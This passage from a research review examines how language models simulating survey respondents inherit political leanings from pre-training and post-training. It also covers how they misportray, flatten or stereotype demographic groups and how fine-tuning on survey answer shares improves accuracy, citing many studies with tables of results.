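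Ceron and colleagues checked the imbalance against the political leanings of news outlets and found a lean in the same direction in the three corpora that record web addresses. This check is limited because it covered only documents the models had already labelled left or right, and the list of outlets had 74 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning ones. Human labels are also uncertain, since two annotators agreed well about environmental protection but only moderately about financial policy.

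Finally, the analysis covers English text and a left-right scale, and Ceron and colleagues state that it does not establish a causal link. To show that pre-training text causes a model's stance, researchers would have to change the text and see whether the stance changes.

### Experiments that change the text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) made the first well-known attempt to measure how pre-training text shapes a model's opinions, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. They collected left-wing, centrist and right-wing text from news sites and Reddit, and continued pre-training two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on each of the six collections. They then scored the models on the political compass, a questionnaire of 62 statements that places respondents on an economic and a social scale, each from −10 to 10.

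Left-wing text generally moved the models left and right-wing text moved them right. The largest reported shift was in RoBERTa, whose social score fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-wing Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average, and news text changed it by 0.64. Training for longer on more partisan text did not drive RoBERTa to the extremes, which suggests that earlier training is hard to override. Both models are very small by current standards, and the questionnaire has vague statements and a disputed scoring method, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size.

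Waight and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment on a larger model, Llama 2 13B, whose original training text included little Chinese. They continued its pre-training separately on three kinds of Chinese documents: state-scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and random web pages from CulturaX. They then gave each version standard post-training in English. If the state's wording had no special effect, the first two versions should have been alike.

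After further training on only 6,400 scripted documents, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Unscripted news and ordinary web pages also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the one trained further on web pages answered yes. The version trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the version trained on scripted news described a democracy. The researchers replicated the experiment with Llama 3.1.

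This is good evidence that training text can cause a model to take a stance, and that the stance can survive post-training. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect is in commercial models. The model saw the 6,400 documents at the end of training, in a language it knew poorly. The same documents scattered among trillions of tokens might have much less effect.

Later training can also move a model's politics in either direction. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports how often a model picked the left-wing of two options before and after fine-tuning on economic texts. The rate was 70% before fine-tuning, 42% after right-leaning texts, 86% after left-leaning texts, and 59% after a balanced set. The order of the options had an even larger effect on the right-tuned model, which picked the left-wing option 23% of the time when that option came second and 62% when it came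 first. A researcher who used a single order could therefore have badly misjudged the effect of the training.

### What post-training changes

An early comparison of base and post-trained models found that they resemble different parts of the public. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models without a persona and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Wasserstein distance divided by its maximum, so 1 is a perfect match. The scores for OpenAI's base model davinci and its post-trained relative text-davinci-003 show the change:

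| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's opinions were closer to those of poorer people than richer ones. Post-training reversed that and opened a new gap, leaving the model closer to liberals than to the very conservative. Liberal, well-educated and well-paid respondents roughly resemble the people OpenAI had reported hiring to rate answers for an earlier model, though Santurkar and colleagues caution that they couldn't trace the opinions to those workers. A post-trained model from another company, AI21 Labs, still resembled its base model, so post-training doesn't always cause this shift.

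The match also got worse for every group in the table, including liberals. The post-trained model usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and no sizeable group of people is that uniform. Santurkar and colleagues relied on token probabilities, which can understate what a post-trained model can report about a group, and the models they tested are long out of date. But *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which compared matched base and post-trained models, also found that post-training greatly reduced variance, and that it increased bias. A single answer from a post-trained model was still more accurate on balance. That advantage should shrink in a large simulated sample, because averaging many answers reduces the error from variance but not the error from bias.

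Some leanings seem to come almost entirely from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models short accounts of incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chose China at odds equivalent to a 46% chance, even though its training text was mostly Chinese. After post-training, the equivalent figure was 95%, and Qwen was the only model that clearly favoured China. In six of the seven families, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect given the developer's home country, although with so few families this could be chance.

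Bladon and Bent accept that base models may have leanings their test doesn't bring out, and there is a hint of one in their figures. In all seven base models, asking in Chinese instead of English moved the answers towards China, by 0.06 to 0.81 on the log-odds scale. If the language had no effect, the chance of all seven moving that way would be 1 in 128. These models had not been post-trained, so the shift most likely comes from the pre-training text.

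The same pattern appears in commercial models, where it is harder to blame on the developer. Waight and colleagues report that nine human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same political questions about China, and found the Chinese answers more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. An American company had no obvious reason to train in that difference deliberately. Still, language, training text and local rules on content tend to go together, and *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out that they are hard to separate from outside.

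These studies are easier to reconcile if the relative influence of pre-training and post-training depends on the question. The web contains plenty of text that leans one way on much-debated policies, and Ceron and colleagues found that post-training did not change the direction of a model's stance but often made it stronger. For a made-up incident between two countries, the corpus may contain no consistent verdict for a base model to reproduce, so post-training can more easily create one.

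The make-up of the text can't be the whole explanation, because models from the same family can differ even though they share most of their training text. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) put 38 statements from Germany's official voting advice tool to seven models and placed each model on a scale based on party seating in the Bundestag. On average, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion were 14% left, and larger ones were 22% left. The 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 were both further left than their smaller versions. Perhaps larger models reproduce the leanings of their text more fully, or respond differently to post-training, but the results don't show which.

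### Default stances and answers under a persona

Most of this evidence concerns a model's default stance, the answer it gives when nobody has told it whom to imitate. A simulated respondent, however, answers under a persona. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the two separately. The difference matters for simulation because a model whose default is far to the left might still answer accurately as a conservative farmer.

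One simplified way to connect them is to treat an answer as a mixture over the kinds of people who might have written it:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(writer | prompt) *P*(answer | writer), summed over kinds of writer.

Without a persona, a model's answer reflects who usually writes in that sort of context. Suppose 80% of the relevant text comes from group A, where 30% support a policy, and 20% from group B, where 70% do. The default answer is then 38% support. A persona from group B should raise B's weight from 20% to 100%. If it raises it to only 60%, the simulated support in group B is 54%, which is 16 points too close to group A's view. Even with the right weights, the model may have learned the wrong answer for B if the corpus contains little text by its members, or mostly text about them by outsiders.

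Santurkar and colleagues found some evidence that a model's default errors persist when it is given a persona. They described 22 groups to the models in three ways and, for each of 500 contentious questions, kept whichever description worked best, which makes personas look better than they would in ordinary use. Most models moved closer to the group they were supposed to represent. But the improvement was usually about the same for every group, so the groups a model matched poorly by default were still the ones it matched poorly with a persona.

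The direction of a model's default lean is a much worse guide to the errors in a simulated sample. Verasight's simulated voters in the 2026 Senate races leaned too far towards Republicans, although studies of default stances mostly find that large commercial models lean left. In Argyle and colleagues' study, GPT-3's errors changed direction from one election to another. Personas that state a party or reflect a past election can easily outweigh the default lean, and they introduce their own errors. A researcher therefore can't correct a simulated sample by measuring how far left the model leans and subtracting that amount.

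A direct test would train otherwise identical models on corpora with different amounts of text by one group, prompt each model to answer survey questions as members of that group, and compare the answers with those of real members. None of these studies did that. Williams and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning a small model on Reddit forums, but the text came only from members of each group who post on Reddit.

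## Misportrayal, flattening and stereotyping of groups

A simulator that answers as "a blind person" can go wrong in several ways, which a single error figure does not distinguish. Misportrayal means answering as outsiders imagine a group would, rather than as its members do. Flattening means showing less variety than exists within the group. Essentialising means treating a group label as the explanation for who someone is. Complaints about stereotyping in simulations usually involve a mixture of these, but each can occur alone.

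### Each error on its own

Suppose a survey asks blind people how hard their bank's website is to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). A quarter answer 3, half answer 4 and a quarter answer 5. Sighted people who imagine being blind overlook some of the obstacles, so they answer 2, 3 and 4 in the same proportions. A simulator that reproduces the sighted people's guesses misportrays blind people. It doesn't flatten them, because its answers vary as much as the real ones. Nor does it exaggerate how much blindness affects their answers, since it makes blind people look more like everyone else than they are.

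A model can flatten groups without misportraying or stereotyping them. Suppose blind and sighted people are equally interested in politics, and each group's answers are spread around an average of 3. If the model answers 3 for everybody, both averages are right and the answers don't depend on blindness, but the variation within each group is lost.

Comparing each group's answer shares with a survey would reveal the other two errors, but not essentialising. Suppose 60% of blind people and 30% of sighted people have low incomes. Of people with low incomes, 70% support a new benefit, compared with 20% of everyone else, and blindness makes no further difference. Support is then 50% among blind people and 35% among sighted people. A simulator that gives every blind persona a 50% chance of supporting the benefit and every sighted persona a 35% chance, whatever their income, reproduces the mix of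 answers in each group exactly. But it attributes the difference between the groups to blindness instead of income. For a blind person without a low income, it gives a 50% chance of support when the right figure is 20%.

### 3,200 people and four models

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared the answers of language models with those of 3,200 Americans. They chose 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members of the group answered as themselves, and 100 outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. They also instructed each model to speak from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers for each identity. The models were Llama 2 Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, both with 7 billion parameters, and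 GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, as they stood in mid-2023.

People and models answered in their own words. One question was what it is like to be a member of a given group in American society. Two more were about political topics on which the compared groups were likely to disagree. Some groups also judged whether messages were offensive or rewrote gloomy messages in a positive way.

To measure resemblance, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings were close together. They then checked whether a model's answers were closer to the nearest member's answer or the nearest outsider's. Five other measures used shared words, average distances, or answers reduced to a five-point scale. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for the question about life in America and 48 for the two political questions. The table shows how many placed the model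 significantly closer to the outsiders.

| Persona | Life in America (of 24) | Politics (of 48) |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 | 15 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 | 27 |
| Non-binary person | 16 | 32 |

On politics, the models' answers also resembled those of outsiders in just over half of the comparisons for women and for Generation Z. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", though the question had nothing to do with sight. Wang and colleagues connect such answers with a long history of others speaking for disabled people. Misportrayal did not appear when the models judged or rewrote messages, since the persona barely changed their answers.

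The counts are less decisive than they look. All six measures examine the same answers, so they are far from independent tests. For many identities, members' and outsiders' answers did not differ significantly, so it means little that a model is closer to one set than the other. The difference was clearest for Black people and Black women, who are not among the groups the models misportrayed most consistently.

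Some of the outsiders may also have used a language model. One of the researchers read eight sets of 100 answers to the question about life in America and judged that a model had probably written 6 of the outsiders' answers about being non-binary, compared with 2 of the members'. For women, the figures were 8 and 0. The researchers did not check the answers about impaired vision. They left the suspect answers in the data. Two of the six measures use the closest human answer, so a few machine-written answers could make the models seem more like outsiders than they are.

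The evidence of flattening is more consistent. By nearly every measure, the answers of all four models varied less than those of real group members. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of the five points on the scale. That comparison isn't quite fair, because people placed their own answers on the scale while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers, but measures taken directly from the text also show less variation. The simulated non-binary people, for example, often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people used the same ones, although one real participant used both "he" and "they".

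Wang and colleagues treat essentialising mainly as an assumption built into any prompt that names an identity. They asked whether such prompts are necessary when the aim is only to collect a wide range of reactions, for example to a new app. They compared demographic labels with personality types, star signs, political leanings and short random biographies that included details such as pets and favourite meals. Demographic labels weren't necessary for any model to produce its widest range of answers. The random biographies usually produced the widest range, though partly because the answers repeated their details. A company that only wants varied feedback can therefore leave race and gender out of its prompts.

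The paper's most direct evidence of essentialising is in an appendix. Changing the identity changed the models' answers more than it changed people's answers or even the outsiders' imitations. When Llama 2 answered as a Black woman, it began most of its answers with "Oh, girl".

### Text about a group and text by its members

Wang and colleagues attribute misportrayal to how identities appear in training text. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so a label like "blind" leads the model to draw on text that mentions blindness, whether or not the author was blind.

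Outsiders can easily write most of the text about a group. Suppose 1% of writers are blind and mention blindness in 10% of what they write, while sighted writers mention it in 0.5%. Blind people bring it up 20 times as often, but they write only 0.1/(0.1 + 0.495), or 17%, of the texts that mention it. The same can happen to a majority whose members seldom mention their own group. If White people are 60% of writers and mention being White in 0.1% of their texts, while everyone else mentions Whiteness in 1% of theirs, White people write 13% of the texts that mention it. This would explain why White people appear in the table alongside two small minorities.

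To test a possible remedy, the researchers replaced the label with a name, such as Darnell Pierre, because names often appear next to text that their owners wrote. They used two names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The names usually brought answers for Black personas closer to what members of the group had written, though not in every model and never completely. White names helped less, which doesn't fit the authorship explanation well, since "White person" was the label that the models misportrayed most on the question about life in America. Perhaps a name like Emily Miller doesn't suggest a race strongly enough. Names also hint at age and class, so authorship may not be the reason they helped. Names don't reveal that someone is blind or non-binary, so this remedy can't be used for the two minorities that the models misportrayed most consistently.

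The prompt may also be part of the problem. "Speak from the perspective of" someone tells the model to imitate, which is what the outsiders were doing. Wang and colleagues tried four wordings, but all of them told the model to play a part, and they compared the wordings only on a question to Black women about holidays. Every model in the study had also gone through post-training, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would make the same error when continuing a blog post by a blind writer, where it has a group member's own words to work from.

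### Why the training loss does not favour narrow answers

The mathematics of cross-entropy, the quantity that pre-training minimises, does not support Wang and colleagues' explanation of flattening. They argue that cross-entropy rewards the likelier output and so discourages a range of answers. But as in the example of sentences about government spending, the average loss, −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ, is lowest when the model's probabilities *q*ₖ equal the frequencies *p*ₖ in the text, including those of rare answers. Any mismatch adds a positive amount, Σ *p*ₖ log(*p*ₖ/*q*ₖ), known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

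Suppose three answers appear in the text 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A model with those same probabilities has a loss of 0.90, using natural logarithms. A model that narrows them to 90%, 8% and 2% has a loss of 1.21. A model that always gives the most common answer has an infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to the other two. The argument would be right if models were scored on their share of correct guesses, because always giving the most common answer maximises that score.

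The result also holds for whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the text's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses. Real training never quite reaches the minimum. But the loss is very high when a model gives almost no probability to something that occurs, so an imperfect fit is more likely to be too broad than too narrow.

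Pre-training can still pass on flattening that is already in the text. If nearly everything written about non-binary people concerns pronouns, a model that fits the text perfectly will write mostly about pronouns when it writes about them. If the views of Black women make up 5% of the text about women, they will also make up 5% of what such a model writes about women, which may be too little but is not erasure. Wang and colleagues did not measure how varied the text about each group is, so we don't know how much of the flattening comes from the text. They expect flattening to persist as long as developers train on online text with this kind of loss, but that prediction doesn't follow from the loss itself.

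### Other causes of narrow answers

The way a program samples tokens can narrow a model's answers even when the model's probabilities are right. A temperature of *T* replaces each probability *q*ₖ with *q*ₖ^(1/*T*), rescaled so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.7, shares of 60%, 30% and 10% become 69%, 26% and 5%, and at 0 the program always picks the most probable answer. Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, so temperature can't explain the flattening in their experiment.

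They also tried GPT-4 at higher temperatures, 1.2 and 1.4. By 1.4 the model was writing nonsense. The count of unusual words had reached the human level, but the other three measures of variety still fell short. Temperature acts on every token, so raising it makes spelling and grammar more random along with opinions.

Post-training is a more likely cause of the narrowing. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from a test of common misconceptions and grouped answers with similar wording. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of the questions with the base version of Qwen3 14B, and for 28.5% with the post-trained version. In another model family, the figure rose from 0% for the base model to 1.5% after training on example answers and 4.0% after training on preferences between pairs of answers. A third family finished at only 0.5%, so the narrowing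 depends a good deal on how the developer post-trains the model.

These were factual questions, which usually have one right answer, so giving it every time is not a fault. Grief-Albert and colleagues provide more relevant evidence for surveys. They found that replies to Pew opinion questions became far more alike after post-training. Neither study tested the models that Wang and colleagues used, but Wang and colleagues say that the extra flatness of the two GPT models is probably due to post-training. The more varied answers of base models are not necessarily more accurate, because a model can also produce variety by rambling.

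Ordinary statistical methods also produce narrow answers. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, took a telephone survey from Taiwan's 2024 elections and used each person's traits and answers to 28 questions to predict their answers to 14 others. They divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a score of 1 means the two were equally spread out. Three language models scored 0.67, 0.84 and 0.85. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.72, and a regression that used only demographic traits scored 0.38. The comparison may favor the language models, because their prompts included the share of the population that gave each answer.

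These statistical methods produce a narrow range of answers because they return a best guess for each profile, which leaves out the variation among people who share it. If profiles explain a fraction *R*² of the variance in people's answers, the best possible predictions of each profile's average answer have a standard deviation *R* times the real one. In the European survey that Suchecki and Florès used, profiles explained 19% of the variance, so perfect predictions would have √0.19, or 44%, of the human spread. A simulator given weak profiles will therefore produce narrow answers if it returns its best guess instead of sampling from the answers such people give, even if its training text contains no prejudice.

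Ku and colleagues also altered the three language models so that they no longer refused requests. The measure of spread rose from 0.85 to 0.90 in one model, but fell from 0.84 to 0.76 in another and from 0.67 to 0.45 in the third. Refusal training is therefore not a general cause of narrow answers. This is compatible with Liu's results, because removing a model's refusals leaves the effects of the rest of its post-training in place.

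### What five hundred answers add

Richer profiles should help if thin ones are part of the problem. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tested this on 1,784 Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their traits, personality, abilities and preferences. GPT-4.1 received all of a person's earlier answers and predicted their responses in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The researchers compared these simulated people, or "digital twins", with simpler versions. In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the simulated and real answers, with distance measured as a fraction of the response scale. The correlation measures how well the simulation ranks people on the same outcome.

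| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic traits | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The extra answers made the model somewhat better at telling people apart but barely improved its predictions of what each person would say. Results were similar with other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

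The first of five distortions the paper describes is insufficient individuation. The twins' answers stayed too close to the answers the model gives without any personal information, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

The second is stereotyping, by which the paper means relying too much on demographics. On average, the full twins' answers differed by 0.132 of the scale from those of the demographic versions, 0.175 from those of the versions with no information, and 0.252 from those of the real people. But even the best possible predictor could produce this order. Suppose demographics explain 10% of the variance in people's answers, *σ*², and the full profile explains 25%. In squared distance, the best predictions from the full profile are then 0.15*σ*² from the best demographic predictions, 0.25*σ*² from the overall average and 0.75*σ*² from the real answers.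 The table has better evidence of over-reliance, since hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy.

The paper calls the third distortion "representation bias". The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Rich profiles therefore did not remove the differences in accuracy between groups that other studies have found with short profiles.

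The remaining two distortions affect nearly everyone. First, the twins had ideological leanings. For example, they trusted other people more than their human counterparts did and were more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Second, they were too rational and too well informed. They tended to answer factual questions correctly, and they did not show the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middle option. Such errors are likely to be largest for groups whose members have good reason to distrust technology or little access to information.

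### When one label does most of the work

In American political simulations, party is usually the label that matters most. In a draft paper, *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) had a range of models answer 30 policy questions in the role of respondents to a large 2021 survey. The models relied heavily on party and showed much less sign of using other traits accurately. For every model, the median error was larger for Republicans than for Democrats, and Pew's digital twins had the same weakness.

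The paper breaks the results down further for one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Group | Respondents | Average error (points) | Issues with the right majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17,673 | 10.3 | 80% |
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 | 90% |
| All Republicans | 4,804 | 29.5 | 80% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 | 50% |

Shor and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates substantially for rare groups such as Black Republicans. The table only partly supports this. The average error for Black Republicans was slightly smaller than for Republicans as a whole, but the model was worse at predicting which side most of them were on. It was right on 15 of 30 issues, no better than chance. This may be because Black Republicans are more evenly divided than other Republicans, since an error of a given size changes the majority more often in a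 closely divided group. Whatever the cause, the simulation can't reliably tell a campaign where most Black Republicans stand. With 121 respondents, the survey's own margin of error is about 9 points on each issue, and the study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a very old model.

A country's name can dominate a simulation in the same way. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Chuyao Wang, 2026) used two small open models to simulate answers to 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. When the profiles contained only gender and age, the median correlation between the simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Further details, from income to political views, did not consistently raise it, and some lowered it.

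Within each country, the simulated answers barely correlated with those of the real people behind the profiles. The median correlation was below 0.03, while a simple regression on five demographic traits, fitted to the real answers, reached 0.21. In a repeated run, about 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random. This resembles the example of the benefit, where the label sets a group's typical answer and the differences within the group follow no pattern. The simulated answers were also flattened, with only about 60% of the human spread.

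The models may be stereotyping when they rely on the country, or they may have learned how countries really do differ. Chuyao Wang points out that the experiment cannot separate such knowledge from national clichés. In either case, the models added little, because the average of a country's neighbours in the same survey ranked the countries about as well and had a typical error of 6% of the scale, compared with 18% for the main simulation.

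Some of what looked like prejudice in this study was an error in interpreting the response scale. The main simulation ranked countries backwards on 11 questions. The reversal was strongest on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish, where the correlation was −0.82. On ten of the 11 questions, a low number meant strong agreement, but the prompt did not say so. Labelling the two ends of the scale in words removed most of the reversal. Someone who saw only the original results could easily have concluded that the model had learned false information about which countries are tolerant.

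A model can also exaggerate one demographic difference and understate another. Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, asked 673 Americans to rate how stimulating they found short Instagram videos. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni predicted the ratings from the same videos and a profile of each person. Both models predicted higher ratings from younger adults, though the real ratings did not differ significantly by age. Women gave higher ratings than men, but both models underestimated the difference. Telling the models to rely less on demographic labels might have corrected the age error, but it would probably have made the gender error worse.

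## Adjusting the simulator to survey data

A researcher with some survey data can use it to adjust the profiles a simulator receives, the model's training, the proportions it returns for each answer, or the mix of completed questionnaires it produces. Each adjustment needs different human data and leaves different errors uncorrected.

| Adjustment | Human data it needs | Errors it can leave |
|---|---|---|
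| Richer profiles | Interviews or earlier answers from each person | Wrong answers on topics the profile doesn't cover |
| Choosing personas | Traits or answers of a reference population | Wrong answers to questions not used in choosing them |
| Fine-tuning on answer shares | Shares for many questions and groups | Wrong links between one person's answers |
| Rescaling the output | Shares for the same or similar questions | Wrong links, and wrong answers within groups |
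| Fitting complete questionnaires | Many answers from each of many respondents | Missing combinations of answers |

### What a two-hour interview adds

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024; revised November 2026) tested how much a richer profile helps. The researchers recruited 1,052 American adults, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life and views on society. The participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again.

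Claude Opus 5.5 predicted each person's answers to 150 General Social Survey questions, using several kinds of profile. The profiles left out the questions being predicted, and the team dropped questions that overlapped with the interview.

| Basis for the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic traits | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
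| Interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The demographic profiles did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. Interviews and survey answers together closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic profiles' performance and people's own consistency.

This seems to contradict *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, where more than 500 earlier answers hardly improved accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the profiles were more relevant to what Park's team predicted. They predicted survey attitudes partly from other survey attitudes, while the earlier study predicted the results of 19 new studies on varied topics. Park's team also found no improvement in economic games, which were further from the profiles' content. The average error there was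 0.27 of the scale with demographic profiles, 0.29 with the combined profiles, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone.

Better predictions of individuals did not produce a realistic population. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%. The average strength of the correlation between two survey items fell from 0.36 to 0.21, but it was 0.12 among real people. Simulated experimental effects were typically 8.2 times as large as the real ones with demographic profiles, and still 4.9 times as large with the combined profiles. A researcher who based a sample size on an effect inflated 4.9 times would recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed.

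The results for groups are more encouraging. Switching from demographic to combined profiles cut the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 points, slightly less than the gap in people's own consistency. But the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

Each participant received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. So researchers using this method still have to find members of an underrepresented group, though they could ask the simulated versions more questions later. Shorter interviews may be enough. When the team randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy only fell from 69.4% to 67.1%. But the remaining fifth came from all parts of a two-hour conversation, so a 24-minute interview might do worse.

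### Choosing whom to simulate

Without interviews, a researcher has to decide which traits to put in a profile. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) found that profiles with several traits brought no clear overall improvement and disproportionately distorted the results for some underrepresented groups. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using an existing survey on the same or a similar question to find the traits that correlate most strongly with the answer. This is sensible, but for a new question it requires an existing survey on a similar enough one.

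A set of personas can also be unrepresentative of the population. In *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a personality questionnaire as the characters in six public persona collections. Its answers were closer to those of a million real people than those it gave without personas, but they still differed substantially.

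Hu's team then built its own pool of over 160,000 personas by having a model summarise what individual people had posted on blogs, Reddit and Twitter. The model answered the questionnaire as each persona, and the team estimated how common each pattern of answers *x* was among real people and among the personas. The weight of a persona with pattern *x* is

*w*(*x*) = density among people / density among personas.

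If a pattern is twice as common among people as among personas, its weight is 2. Hu and colleagues kept the 70% of personas with the highest weights. They then used optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the least total change, and sampled personas more often if their answers needed little change to match human ones. They report that the resulting set matched human data better than the existing collections.

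This approach has two problems. First, it selects personas by the model's answers, so it can compensate for a faulty model by choosing the wrong people. If the model makes everyone too agreeable, the method will favour personas of disagreeable people. The agreeableness scores will then look right, but answers on other topics, such as immigration, may still be wrong. Second, neither selection nor weighting can add people who are missing from the pool. Hu's team removed non-English text and kept only authors with at least six posts that passed its quality filters, so its pool excludes people who write little online.

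*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared sources of personas across five survey datasets. On the General Social Survey, the total variation distance from the human shares was 0.169 for personas inferred from film reviews and 0.163 for those inferred from shopping histories. Naming one trait, such as an age band, came closer, at 0.151. The inferred personas did worse partly because the model had to guess each reviewer's or shopper's demographics and often assigned them to the wrong group. Results improved substantially when the researchers supplied the correct groups. Personas built from people's other answers to the target survey worked best on new questions, with especially large gains for small groups, but building them requires surveying members of those groups first.

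### Training on answer shares

Fine-tuning changes how the model uses a profile. For question *q* and group *g*, let *h*ₖ be the share of real people who choose option *k*, and *m*ₖ the probability the model gives it. The loss is

*L* = average over *q* and *g* of Σ *h*ₖ log(*h*ₖ/*m*ₖ),

where the sum is over the options. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that pre-training also reduces, here measured against survey answers instead of text. Since it penalises a model heavily for almost ruling out an option that people choose, this kind of training works against flattening.

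Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) applied this loss to four base models in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*. Their dataset, SubPOP, gives the share of each of 22 American groups that chose each answer to a survey question. They trained the models on 3,229 Pew survey questions, then tested them on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between the predicted and human answer shares for three of the models.

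| | New Pew topics, prompt only | New Pew topics, fine-tuned | General Social Survey, prompt only | General Social Survey, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |

Assigning equal shares to all answer options gave an error of 0.178 on the Pew questions and 0.208 on the General Social Survey. A new sample drawn from the human respondents gave an error of about 0.03 on both. Fine-tuning reduced the error by roughly a third or more, and a small fine-tuned model had a lower error than a large model that was only prompted. Suh and colleagues report a largest reduction of 46%, but the averages in their main table imply at most 42%.

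The improvement was similar across groups, perhaps because each had the same number of training examples. For Llama 2 7B, fine-tuning closed 38% to 54% of the gap between the prompted model's error and human sampling error in each of the 22 groups. For groups absent from training, such as age bands, it closed an average of 43%. The fine-tuned model was also using the group's name, since naming the right education group brought its answers reliably closer to that group's than naming another group did, which was not the case before fine-tuning.

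This is good evidence that a model can apply what it learns to a new group label, but weaker evidence that it can do so for new people, because a 25-year-old's answers could have been in the training data, grouped by party or region instead of age. The test groups were also large and made up of Americans who answer Pew surveys. Although the fine-tuning data didn't include the test questions, some of the improvement could come from the model recalling published results.

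More training data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set gave 72% to 78% of the full improvement. Suh's team estimates that Mistral 7B would need 25 times as much data to reduce the distance on the Pew questions from 0.096 to 0.07. That would take about 80,000 questions if all the data came from new ones.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same loss with countries as the groups. They trained seven models on World Values Survey answers from 46 countries and held out questions, countries or both for testing. They also reran each test after replacing the country in the prompt with another chosen at random. If the wrong country gives nearly the same error, the model has mostly learned how people in general answer such questions. The table shows Wasserstein distances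 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the post-trained Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Prompt only | Fine-tuned, wrong country | Fine-tuned, right country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New African countries, familiar questions | 0.139 | 0.077 | 0.060 |
| Familiar countries, new questions | 0.130 | 0.077 | 0.073 |
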